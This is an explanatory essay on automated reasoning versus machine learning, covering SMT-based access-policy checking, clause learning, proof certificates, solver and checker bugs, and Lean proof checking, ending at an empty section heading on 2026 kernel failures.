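# Automated reasoning, machine learning and the word "AI"

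## Two families of artificial intelligence and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things people associate with intelligence, such as drawing conclusions, recognising objects or using language. The field has always used more than one method. Automated reasoning builds programs that derive or check conclusions using the rules of a formal logic. Machine learning builds systems by fitting adjustable numbers to data instead of having a programmer write the rules. Today's chatbots and image generators are built this way. People act on answers from both kinds of system, but the grounds for relying on those answers differ.

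### One question put to two systems

Suppose an organisation keeps a file on a cloud server, and a list of access rules determines who can open it. The security officer wants to know whether anyone outside the organisation can ever read the file under these rules.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes a checking tool at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and includes an example small enough to follow by hand. A university course stores an exam and its answers in one folder. One list of access rules lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both files. A second list lets everyone read everything in the folder but forbids students to read the answers. Under either list, the system refuses any request that no rule allows, and a "deny" rule overrides an "allow" rule. The second list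 looks careful because it explicitly protects the answers.

The tool passes the problem to a solver, a program that searches automatically for an assignment satisfying a set of formulas, or for a proof that there is none. (SMT, "satisfiability modulo theories", is a type of solver that can handle text patterns and numbers.) First the tool turns the rules into a formula about three unknowns: the person p, the action a and the file r. The alternative list becomes

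(a = read ∧ r is in the folder) ∧ ¬(a = read ∧ p = student ∧ r = answers)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The officer's question adds that a = read, that r = answers, and that p is neither a student nor an assistant. The solver looks for values that make all of this true together, and p = visitor does it. The answers are in the folder, so the first bracket holds. A visitor is not a student, so the ban does not apply. Any member of the public can read the exam answers.

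For the list that names only students and assistants, the search shows that no values can work, because every rule that grants access requires p to be a student or an assistant and the question excludes both. This result covers every name that could appear in a request. Backes and colleagues report that some AWS customers had tried to list all possible requests instead and soon found this intractable.

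A language model takes the same rules as text and writes a plausible reply. The reply may well be correct, and it usually comes with a clear explanation. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) measured both the accuracy of models' judgments and the consistency of their explanations. Models judged 20 requests against each of 587 AWS policies (rule lists of the kind above), which allowed half of the requests. The reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, judged 59.1 to 67.9% of requests correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Yet their explanations were very consistent. When a model explained a policy, rebuilt the policy from that explanation and then explained the rebuilt version, the two explanations scored 90.7 to 96.0% on a measure of similarity in meaning. Models newer than these 2025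 ones would probably do better. But the officer's question contains the word "ever", so a single overlooked request makes a "no" false.

If either system answers "yes" and names a visitor who can open the file, the officer can test the answer by trying that request, so it hardly matters which system gave it. The source matters more when the answer is "no". A language model's "no" is evidence, and its strength depends on how accurate the model has been on similar questions. If the solver works correctly and the translation into formulas is faithful, its "no" holds for every request that the formulas describe.

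However, the solver's answer depends on what "outside" means, which the officer has to define before the solver can start. In AWS's commercial version, the customer chooses a zone of trust, which can be a whole organisation or a single account, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. A colleague in another department may therefore count as an insider or an outsider depending on that choice, even if the rules stay the same. The analysis also covers only what the rules permit. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the product does not check access logs to find out whether an outsider has opened the file, and it has no information about the users or settings in an outside account.

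### The basic vocabulary

A formula is a statement in a formal language, whose grammar is exact enough for a program to process. "p = student" is a formula, and so is the longer expression above. An axiom is a formula that a proof may use without proving it. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom, is a stated assumption, or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule of deduction. Checking a proof therefore requires only testing each formula, not judging whether the argument is persuasive.

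A specification is a formal statement of what a system should do or what a theorem should state. "No one except students and assistants can read this folder" becomes a specification once someone writes it as a formula. Backes and colleagues let users write specifications in the same language as the access rules, to set a limit on the access those rules may grant. Formal methods use mathematical logic to specify software, hardware or protocols and to prove things about them. Their central activity is formal verification, which means proving that a mathematical model of a system meets a written specification in every case the model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases someone thought to run.

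A reasoning system is sound if it never accepts a false conclusion from true premises, and complete if it can derive every conclusion that follows from them. For the officer, a sound checker never certifies a file as closed when the rules leave it open, and a complete checker certifies every file that really is closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness higher, and the access example shows why. An incomplete checker wastes time with some false alarms, but an unsound one can certify an open file as closed. AWS's product also favors soundness. In the rare cases where it cannot determine whether a rule admits an outsider, it reports that the rule does.

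Even with a complete method, a program can run out of time or memory before it finds a proof or a counterexample. Wildcards in the access rules (a star that stands for any run of characters) put the AWS problem in a class that no known method solves quickly in every case. Backes and colleagues still found that the solver answered 99% of real questions in under 160 milliseconds.

The word "model" causes confusion because the two families use it differently. In formal verification, a model is a mathematical description of the system under study, written by a person or a program. In machine learning, a model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Meert, De Laet and De Raedt, gives the example of a mail filter, a function that takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". They adopt a standard definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, under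 which a machine learns if its performance at a specific task improves with experience.

Training fits a function to data by adjusting the numbers the function contains. A large language model has billions of these numbers. The training program measures how far the function's output is from the data, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. For a language model, the data are mostly text and the basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train the model further on answers that people or automatic checks have rated.

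A generative model produces text, images or code by sampling, which means drawing at random from a probability distribution it learned in training. Suppose a language model reaches the point in its reply where the verdict belongs, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "no" and 0.1 to "yes". The surrounding program draws one of the two words with those probabilities, adds it to the text and moves on to the next word, though some settings make it always take the likelier word. A user who asks the same question ten times may get one reply that contradicts the other nine. The 0.9 measures how well "no" continues the text, given the training. It may correlate with the probability that the file really is closed, but nothing in the procedure makes the two numbers equal.

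### Where the techniques belong

Symbolic AI works on explicit symbols and rules. It includes automated reasoning and classic expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Machine learning includes generative models as well as systems that only classify or predict.

| Technique | Family | Where its knowledge comes from | What its answer amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers and proof assistants (programs that check proofs written in a formal language) | Symbolic AI | Formulas that someone has written down | A conclusion that follows from the formulas |
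| Rule-based expert systems | Symbolic AI | "If–then" rules that specialists supply | A conclusion as good as the rules |
| Spam filters, recommenders | Machine learning | Past examples and user feedback | A prediction with a measurable error rate |
| Language and image generators | Machine learning | Very large collections of text or images | A sample from a learned distribution |

Much of AI fits neither family neatly, and probabilistic reasoning is the clearest case. A medical program may store a network of diseases, symptoms and tests, with numbers for how strongly each affects the others, and use it to calculate the probability of pneumonia given a cough and a positive X-ray. The calculation follows the laws of probability as strictly as a proof follows logic. The numbers, as Meert and colleagues point out, may come from doctors or from data. If they are poor, the diagnosis will be poor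 even when the calculation is correct.

Heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to decide which possible steps to try next, appears in both families. Chess programs and solvers both use it. Optimisation, the search for the best value of some quantity, is also hard to assign to one family. A scheduling program may prove that no better timetable exists, or it may stop at one that looks good. Training a neural network is also optimisation, normally without proof that the result is the best available.

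The people who classify computing research have had the same difficulty placing automated reasoning. The Association for Computing Machinery's subject classification (ACM 1998) listed deduction and theorem proving under artificial intelligence, next to learning, search, robotics and vision. Its 2012 revision moved automated reasoning under logic. In a newsletter that December, the Association for Automated Reasoning objected that this weakened a historic connection. It noted that computer vision had stayed under AI even though it also had its own separate conferences.

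Automated reasoning and machine learning have both been part of AI since the field began. The Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems, dates from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth summer meeting that gave AI its name. The proposal for that meeting included neural networks among its topics, as Bender (2026) recounts in an essay critical of the term "AI". In the same decade, Arthur Samuel was writing a checkers program that improved by playing.

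The word "reasoning" does not separate the two families either. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that researchers apply it to deduction and probability, where a formal proof typically links question to answer, and also to analogy and induction, where there may be no such proof. A panel report from AAAI (2025), the main scholarly association for AI, distinguishes sound formal reasoning, whose conclusions are guaranteed correct, from any other kind, whose conclusions are "merely plausible". When the association's community survey asked which properties a process must have to count as reasoning, only 37.4% of respondents picked guaranteed correctness, while 77.5% picked the ability to incorporate knowledge. In current commercial use, a "reasoning model" is a language model that writes intermediate steps, which are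 not guaranteed to be valid.

### Capability, track record and guarantee

A system's capability is what it can do. Its track record is how often it has done it in cases that someone checked. A guarantee is a statement that follows from stated assumptions and covers every case in a stated class.

Checkers shows all of these in one game. Samuel's program learned to play well enough to beat one of the best players in the United States, and by the early 1990s a later program, Chinook, outperformed every human player. Playing at that level is a capability, and the games each program won are its track record. No track record, however long, could rule out a stronger opponent. Researchers have since solved checkers, which means that a program can play so well that no opponent, human or machine, can do better than draw. This is a guarantee that covers even opponents the program has never played, though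 it applies only to checkers.

In access control, the best current systems without a guarantee have respectable records. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to work out who should have access to what in 228 real software projects, using only scattered code, comments and documentation. One set of models wrote the access rules, and different models wrote test requests with the expected verdicts. The researchers reviewed 390 of those tests by hand and found that 91.5 to 96.9% were correct, depending on the group. These percentages apply to tests like those in the sample, but a developer cannot use them to identify which of the remaining tests are wrong. Both sets of models also drew on the same evidence, so they may have made the same mistakes.

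Still, a solver could not have started this job, because nobody had written the intentions down as formulas. The policies people had written were also often invalid, with between 40.6 and 55.7% of the projects' existing policies failing the official validity check for their language. A system without a guarantee may be more capable than one with a guarantee, and for many tasks it is the only kind available.

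A guarantee covers only what its specification states. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model that drafts access rules with a verifier that checks each draft and returns the failures. On 200 tasks with an independently prepared reference policy, the combination produced a policy exactly equivalent to the reference in 89.0% of cases, against 66.0% for the same model alone. The paper also gives an example of an error the verifier cannot catch, in which a musician wants her band members to be able to download the tracks of her new album. If the formal vocabulary records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download them, and every later check will pass. The specification gap is the difference between what someone stated and proved and what people wanted. Only a person or a model that goes back to the original request can notice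 it.

Calling all of these systems AI can lead people to trust some too much and others too little. Someone who hears that AI can prove that outsiders cannot open a file may trust a chatbot just as much when it says the same. Someone who knows that chatbots invent facts may distrust a solver's proof for no good reason, or may assume that a system with no guarantee must be weak. Scientific American notes that neural networks have been outpacing symbolic systems since the early 2010s, and they did so by performing better. Vatsa and colleagues cite a recent example, a programme run by the AI company Anthropic in which around fifty partners using its Claude Mythos model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, with no guarantee about the flaws that the model missed. The bugs that Anthropic described in detail were mostly memory-handling errors, which can show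 up as crashes. A program that lets user A read user B's record does not crash as a result, and this access is a flaw only if someone has stated that user A should not have it.

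## How solvers search for proofs and counterexamples

The solver in the access example reached its answers without trying every possible name. Most modern solvers guess a value, derive what follows from it, and record a new rule whenever a guess fails. The simplest work on Boolean satisfiability (SAT). They take a formula whose variables can only be true or false, and either find values that make the formula true or show that no such values exist.

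### Guessing, propagating and learning

A SAT solver takes its input as a list of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and a solution has to make every clause in the list true. Here are five clauses over four variables:

1. a ∨ b
2. ¬a ∨ c
3. ¬b ∨ c
4. ¬c ∨ d
5. ¬c ∨ ¬d

No clause fixes the value of a variable, so the solver makes a decision by picking a variable and guessing its value. Suppose it guesses that a is true. Clause 1 then holds. In clause 2, ¬a is false, so c must be true. This step is called unit propagation. When every part of a clause except one is false, the remaining part must be true. In the same way, clause 4 forces d to be true. But clause 5 requires c or d to be false, and both are true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

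A modern solver traces the conflict to its cause before going back, whereas a naive program would go straight back and try a = false. Clause 5 failed because c and d were both true, and d was true only because c was. The guess about a mattered only because it made c true. Clauses 4 and 5 together imply ¬c, because clause 4 requires it if d is false and clause 5 requires it if d is true. The solver therefore adds ¬c to the list as clause 6, a learned clause.

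Next the solver backjumps, undoing its guesses as far back as the learned clause allows. Clause 6 has only one part and holds regardless of any guess, so the solver returns to the beginning. If it had guessed fifty unrelated variables before a, it would undo those guesses too. With c false, clause 2 forces a to be false, clause 3 forces b to be false, and clause 1 then fails. This second conflict doesn't depend on any guess, so the five clauses are unsatisfiable. The solver made one guess, whereas a table of all combinations has 16 rows.

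Without clause 5, the first guess would have succeeded, because a, c and d all being true satisfies the other four clauses.

This method is called conflict-driven clause learning. A learned clause follows from the original ones, so adding it never removes a solution, and it prevents the solver from repeating the same mistake elsewhere in the search. The solver uses a rule of thumb to choose which variable to guess next. A bad choice can make the search thousands of times longer, but it cannot make a correct solver give a wrong answer.

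### Statements about all objects

A SAT formula cannot express "every student can read the exam" unless someone lists the students. First-order logic can, because it has the phrases "for all" and "there exists" and variables that range over objects. The step that combined clauses 4 and 5 is an instance of resolution, the rule that lets us infer p ∨ r from p ∨ q and ¬q ∨ r. In 1965 J. Alan Robinson extended resolution to first-order logic, so the same step also works on clauses about objects in general.

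Suppose the clauses are ¬student(x) ∨ reads(x, exam), which holds for every x, and student(dana). To prove that Dana can read the exam, the program adds the opposite, ¬reads(dana, exam), and looks for a contradiction. Unification finds a substitution that makes reads(x, exam) and reads(dana, exam) identical, which here is replacing x with dana. Resolution then gives ¬student(dana), which contradicts student(dana). Resolving these two leaves the empty clause, which has no parts and so can never be true.

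Jacques Herbrand showed in 1930 that a contradictory set of clauses always yields a contradiction after finitely many substitutions of particular objects. But a program that generated all those substitutions in advance would produce far too many to be useful. With unification, a program makes a substitution only when it needs one to resolve two clauses against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pairing of resolution with unification one of the most important developments in the field. Resolution is refutation complete, meaning that if a set of clauses is contradictory, some sequence of resolution steps reaches the empty clause.

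Finding that sequence is still hard. In the encyclopedia's four-clause example, a program that resolves every available pair in repeated rounds needs 21 lines to reach the contradiction and derives the same formula six times. A program that always works from its latest result needs eight lines. Research problems can take hundreds of thousands of steps, so the search strategy often determines whether the program finds a proof.

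### Arithmetic and data structures

Most questions about software involve numbers, text or lists. These can be encoded entirely as true-or-false variables only if their size is limited, and the encoding is often clumsy. SMT solvers, such as the one in the access example, instead pair a SAT solver with a specialised procedure for each kind of data.

A formula might require three constraints on whole numbers to hold: x < 3, y > 1 and x > y. The SAT solver treats them as three unrelated variables and sets all three to true. An arithmetic procedure then checks whether any whole numbers satisfy all three. None do, because y must be at least 2, which means x must be at least 3. The procedure returns a new clause saying that at least one of the constraints is false, and the SAT solver uses it like any learned clause. Since the formula requires all three, there is no other assignment to try, and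 the answer is "unsatisfiable". If the third constraint were "x > y or x = 0", the SAT solver would switch to x = 0, and the arithmetic procedure would accept x = 0 and y = 2. The original constraints would also have a solution if fractions were allowed (x = 2.5, y = 1.5), so whoever writes the formula has to specify the kind of number.

Z3, which Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner developed at Microsoft Research, is among the most widely used SMT solvers. It has procedures for integers, real numbers, the fixed-width numbers inside processors, and arrays, whose basic law is that reading a position just after writing to it returns the value written. Another procedure handles equality, using the rule that if a = b, any property of a is also a property of b. For statements that begin with "for all", Z3 substitutes particular terms for the variable and tries to derive a contradiction, but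 it may never find one.

### What each output means

"Satisfiable" comes with an assignment (in the access example, the visitor), and anyone can check it by putting the values into the formula.

"Unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect unless the solver also writes a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, explains a common format called LRAT, in which each line gives a new clause and the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it. For the five clauses above, two lines are enough:

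- Clause 6: ¬c, from clauses 4 and 5.
- Clause 7: the empty clause, from clauses 6, 2, 3 and 1.

To test the first line, the checker assumes the opposite, that c is true. Clause 4 then makes d true, and clause 5 fails, so the line is correct. For the second line, the checker starts from clause 6, which makes c false. Clauses 2 and 3 then make a and b false, and clause 1 fails. The checker never guesses or searches, because the certificate lists the clauses in the order the checker uses them. Such a program can be small enough for people to prove it correct, which nobody has done for a solver the size of Z3. The kernel of a proof assistant uses the same idea.

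An older format, DRAT, leaves out the clause numbers, so the checker has to find them itself. Both formats also allow some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones but cannot make a satisfiable list unsatisfiable. Solvers need such clauses to justify certain shortcuts, such as treating two mirror-image cases as one.

"Unknown" means that the solver gave up, usually because its procedures do not cover the formula completely. A timeout means only that the user's time limit ran out. Neither is evidence for or against a solution, and a timeout can depend even on the order of the input. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, shuffled the constraints within each query, which leaves the meaning unchanged, and timed Z3 and another solver, cvc5, on 60,000 of the resulting variants. They called a query unstable if the standard deviation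 of its run times was at least as large as the average, or if a substantial share of its variants timed out while others finished. Among hard queries from one type of software checking, 29% were unstable for Z3. Some queries took nearly sixteen minutes in their original order and almost no time in a better one.

### Wrong answers and the case for certificates

Researchers usually prove that a solving method is correct before they rely on it. *Satisfiability Modulo Extensional Constant Arrays (Extended Version)* (2026) presents a method for arrays and proves two theorems about it. The first is that the method never reports "unsatisfiable" for constraints that have a solution. The second is that if the method runs out of useful steps without reporting "unsatisfiable", a solution exists. These theorems cover the method's rules but not mistakes in the program that implements them, which may have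 hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

Such mistakes are not rare. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) took formulas that had exposed bugs before, cut pieces out and filled the gaps with new expressions from generators that a language model had written. They ran about ten million of these formulas through Z3 and cvc5 and looked for crashes and disagreements. They reported 45 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 43. Of the 45, 35 were crashes, which are a nuisance but do not mislead anyone. In six cases a solver correctly reported "satisfiable" but supplied an assignment that did not satisfy the formula. The other four were soundness bugs, in which one solver reported "satisfiable" and another "unsatisfiable" for the same formula. Three of the Z3 bugs had been present for over six years.

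A wrong "unsatisfiable" is the most dangerous of these, because in verification "unsatisfiable" usually means that no error exists. In an example from Philipp that can be checked by hand, a set must contain 0, have no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and have four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, yet Z3 in its default configuration answered "unsatisfiable" in every version Philipp tried. Philipp reported this and other defects to the solvers' maintainers on 18 November 2026. Within three days the Z3 maintainers had closed all three reports about their solver, two of them with a fix.

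With a certificate, such an error leaves the user without an answer but does not produce a false assurance, since a correct checker rejects the faulty step. The SAT Competition, the main annual contest for SAT solvers, has therefore counted an "unsatisfiable" answer as solved only if a checker accepts the solver's proof in time. It also disqualifies a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" for a problem with a known solution (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The organisers of a related contest, the PB Competition, test every satisfying assignment, but for an "unsatisfiable" answer they check only that no other solver found a solution. They warn on their results page, *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), that such an answer "is not reliable".

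According to Codel and colleagues, checking a proof takes about as long as finding it, though LRAT proofs are much faster to check. SMT certificates must also justify the arithmetic and the handling of data structures. The existing formats for them have gaps, and most verification tools still accept the solver's answer without checking a certificate. Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates and had AI agents write checkers for them, along with proofs that the checkers are correct. The checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 queries in the test set, but these queries came from Philipp's own example programs and the checkers themselves, so the result does not show how much of other people's code the method would cover.

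Checking a solver's proofs often uncovers no errors. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) concerns claims that a circuit is the smallest possible. Such a claim requires a circuit of the stated size, which anyone can test, and a refutation showing that no smaller circuit works, which previously depended on trusting the solver. When the researchers required a checked proof of each refutation, all 111 passed. This does not show that the next refutation will pass, though the researchers remark that such a result makes certification look unnecessary.

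Checkers can be wrong too. The checker in that study was drat-trim, a standard tool. Philipp found that it reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so −010 becomes −8, and it can therefore accept a false proof that a satisfiable formula has no solution. Solvers do not normally write numbers that way, so the 111 results are probably unaffected. Philipp also found that a solver, Sundance, ignored commands to withdraw an assumption. It produced a valid proof about a different problem from the one its user had posed, and a formally verified checker accepted the proof. A certificate therefore helps only if the checker reads the original problem directly.

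### Two open problems that solvers settled

In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington published three equations from which all the laws of Boolean algebra follow, that is, the laws of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If + means "or" and n means "not", this equation is true. The hard question was whether all the other laws of Boolean algebra follow from it and the rules that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter. Neither Robbins nor Huntington could prove that they do, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem.

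People did much of the preparation. S. Winker showed by hand, using ideas from computer searches, that the conjecture would follow if every algebra obeying Robbins's equation had two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory then gave his program EQP the Robbins equation and the denial of Winker's condition, n(x + y) ≠ n(x) for all x and y, and had it search for a contradiction. EQP had the rules about order and grouping built into unification, so it did not waste steps rearranging sums. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that EQP found the contradiction on 10 October 1996, after about eight days of computing with about 30 megabytes of memory.

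McCune's announcement of the EQP result states that "proofs found by programs are always questionable." EQP could not yet write out a proof in full detail, so McCune used its result to guide a second program, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem. A third program, simple enough for people to read, checked Otter's proof.

The second problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete Pythagorean triple. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that the division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for those from 1 to 7,825, and therefore impossible for the full set of positive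 whole numbers.

They gave each number a variable that is true if the number is in the first group. Each triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause (x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) prevents all three from being in the second group, and (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅) prevents all three from being in the first. After they removed numbers that could not affect whether a valid split exists, the formula for the numbers up to 7,825 had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

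Clause learning alone would have been too slow, so one solver first split the problem into a million parts. At each split, it chose a variable whose value would simplify the remaining formula as much as possible. It then split each part again to guide a clause-learning solver through that part. With the usual rules for choosing variables, the job would have taken an estimated 300,000 hours of processor time. After Heule tuned those rules by hand, it took about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 processor cores.

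The answer for 7,824 is a list of numbers that a computer can check in a second, but the proof for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked the whole proof in about 16,000 processor hours and published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can regenerate it. The program that translated the problem into clauses has only 19 lines, so a person can check it by reading it.

Only the last step of the proof is easy to follow. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 fall in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so adding 7,825 to either group would complete a triple there. The reason those four numbers must be split this way is buried in the 200-terabyte proof, which Heule and colleagues liken to "a giant heap of random information". They leave open whether there is a proof that a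 person could understand.

### What the limits forbid, and current performance

In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that SAT is NP-complete. Every problem whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly translates into SAT, so a method that solved every SAT problem quickly would solve all of those quickly too. Most researchers believe no such method exists. If they are right, every solver will be slow on some formulas, and larger versions of those formulas will soon take too long for any computer to solve. This limit applies to the worst case, so solvers can still be fast on everyday formulas, as in the access example.

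Competition results show both sides of this. In 2025 the winner of the SAT Competition's main track solved 327 of 400 problems within 5,000 seconds each on a single processor core. Many of these problems were new, and the organisers had looked for difficult ones. The 2026 results show how little extra hardware can add. According to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe that entered the contest, these were the winning scores:

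| Track in 2026 | Time limit per problem | Most processor time per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 core-seconds | 276 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 core-seconds | 300 |
| 800 cores | 200 seconds | 160,000 core-seconds | 301 |

The winners differed in software as well as hardware, but the one with 32 times as much processor time solved only 9% more problems. The scores are not comparable with those of 2025, because the set of problems changes every year. A version of SAtRes that checked its proof while it ran was also entered and did significantly worse.

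Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. Validity is only semi-decidable. A complete search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but it may run forever on a formula that is not valid. A user who has waited a week therefore cannot know whether the search will ever find a proof.

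This does not rule out an answer in a particular case. No algorithm can decide in general whether a finite set of equations is enough for Boolean algebra, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but EQP settled the question for Robbins's set. Many useful parts of the logic are also decidable. At SMT-COMP, the annual contest for SMT solvers, one division covers equality problems without "for all" or "there exists". SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) shows that the solver Yices2 solved all 3,821 problems, in under half a second each on average. In the division that allows those phrases, the best solver solved 1,714 of 4,426 problems and timed out on the rest, according to SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025).

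Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 concerns arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. If a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a program can list them, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Neither a faster computer nor a human mathematician working from the same axioms can settle these statements. Adding an axiom can settle a particular statement, but the larger set will leave others open.

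This kind of arithmetic comes up in practice. SMT-COMP's *ANIA (Single Query Track)* (2025) covers formulas that combine arrays, multiplication of whole numbers and "for all". The best solver answered 9 of 78. Only seven of its 69 failures were timeouts, so in most cases it stopped early without an answer. Gödel's theorem does not show that any of those 69 formulas is unprovable, and better methods may solve many of them.

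The theorem does not make finite questions unanswerable either. A long enough search was bound to settle whether the numbers up to 7,825 can be divided into two groups with no complete triple in either. Whether division eventually becomes impossible with three or more groups is open. Heule and colleagues conjecture that it does for every number of groups. They add that each case might have only proofs like theirs, growing so fast from one case to the next that the general statement is true but unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics.

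## How proof assistants check a proof, and when the checker is wrong

A proof assistant goes through a finished argument step by step and accepts or rejects it, as a certificate checker does for a solver, but it works for mathematics in general. Many mathematicians use Lean, introduced in 2013 by Leonardo de Moura, one of the developers of Z3. A nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), has supported it since 2023, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Every proof in Lean has to pass the kernel, a small program that does the checking. In 2026 people working with language models found several ways to make the kernel accept a false statement.

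### A statement as a type, a proof as a term

Programming languages sort values into types. The value 7 is a number, "exam" is a piece of text, and a function that measures the length of a text has the type text → number. A compiler uses these types to reject nonsense, such as measuring the length of 7. Lean treats statements as types too. The values of such a type, which Lean users call terms, are the proofs of the statement, so a false statement should be a type with no terms.

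Here is a complete Lean proof that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line gives the statement for any two propositions A and B. The arrow means "implies", and it is the same arrow as in text → number because a proof of an implication is a function. Here the function must turn any proof of A ∧ B into a proof of B ∧ A. The second line defines it as taking a proof h, splitting it into its two halves and joining them in the opposite order.

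The kernel works out the type of each piece, starting from the inside:

| Term | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| h | A ∧ B | The function assumes it |
| h.right | B | The right half of a proof of A ∧ B proves B |
| h.left | A | The left half proves A |
| And.intro h.right h.left | B ∧ A | And.intro joins a proof of one statement and a proof of another, in that order |
| The whole function | A ∧ B → B ∧ A | It takes a term of the first type and returns one of the second |

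The last type is the one in the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had written h.left before h.right, the function would have had the type A ∧ B → A ∧ B, and the kernel would have rejected it. The result does not depend on what A and B mean or how anyone found the term. *microlean macrolean*, a course project report from MIT, points out that theorem proving in a system like this "is just type checking".

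Research mathematics needs richer types. A proof that every whole number n has some property is a function that takes n and returns a proof for that n, so the type of the output depends on the input. Types can also contain calculations, so the kernel may have to work out 2 + 2 before it can accept a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. Users also define new kinds of data, and some definitions are nested. A folder, for example, might consist of a name and a list of further folders. The kernel has to check that the definition makes sense and generate the rule for proving things about all folders. Each of these features adds code to the kernel, and a mistake in that code can make the kernel accept a false theorem.

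### What need not be trusted

Most people don't write long terms by hand. They use tactics, programs that search for a term and pass it to the kernel. Tactics can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists one in grind, an automatic tactic, which could treat two copies of the same number as different and in one case produced a proof that the kernel rejected. The bug could waste a user's time but could not make Lean accept a false theorem.

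The kernel also checks proofs that come from plugins and language models. If a model misstates a lemma or skips a step and the resulting term has the wrong type, the kernel rejects it. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof from a system whose other answers they would not rely on. They still have to rely on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. In Lean, this includes the kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel into machine code, the hardware and the axioms.

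In the 1970s Robin Milner built a proof assistant called LCF in Edinburgh and designed a programming language, ML, to support it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, explains how ML protects the kernel. "Theorem" is an abstract type, and the only functions that can create a value of that type are the rules of inference. The rest of the program can combine these functions in any way, but it cannot create a theorem without them. Once the steps have run, the system can discard the proof. Isabelle and HOL Light work this way.

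N. G. de Bruijn, who started the Automath project in the Netherlands in the late 1960s, wanted the system to write out the whole proof so that a sceptic could check it with a different program, ideally one small enough to write at home. Researchers call this de Bruijn's criterion. Lean meets it by keeping its proof terms, which it can export to independent checkers, although the terms take up a lot of memory.

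### Landmarks that people formalised

Until recently people wrote formal proofs themselves, which took so long that they did so only for proofs that were important and hard to check.

According to the four-colour theorem, any flat map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a program that checked more cases than any reader could. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of about 60,000 lines in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The formal proof covered both the computer calculations and the mathematics around them.

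The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but after several years the referees said they were only 99% certain of it. Hales then led a team of about twenty people who finished a formal proof in HOL Light and Isabelle in 2014. Checking the proof's inequalities took about 5,000 processor hours.

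The Liquid Tensor Experiment began with a proof that Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn worked out in his head during one week in July 2019. He was not sure the proof was correct, and in December 2020 he publicly asked for a formal check. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, about a dozen mathematicians contributed, and by the end of May 2021 Lean had accepted the part that worried him most. Lean accepted the rest in July 2022.

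All three checks confirmed the theorem. But they were weak tests of the kernels, because everyone involved wanted a correct proof, and an honest author is unlikely to prove a false theorem by accidentally triggering a rare kernel bug.

### The kernel failures of 2026

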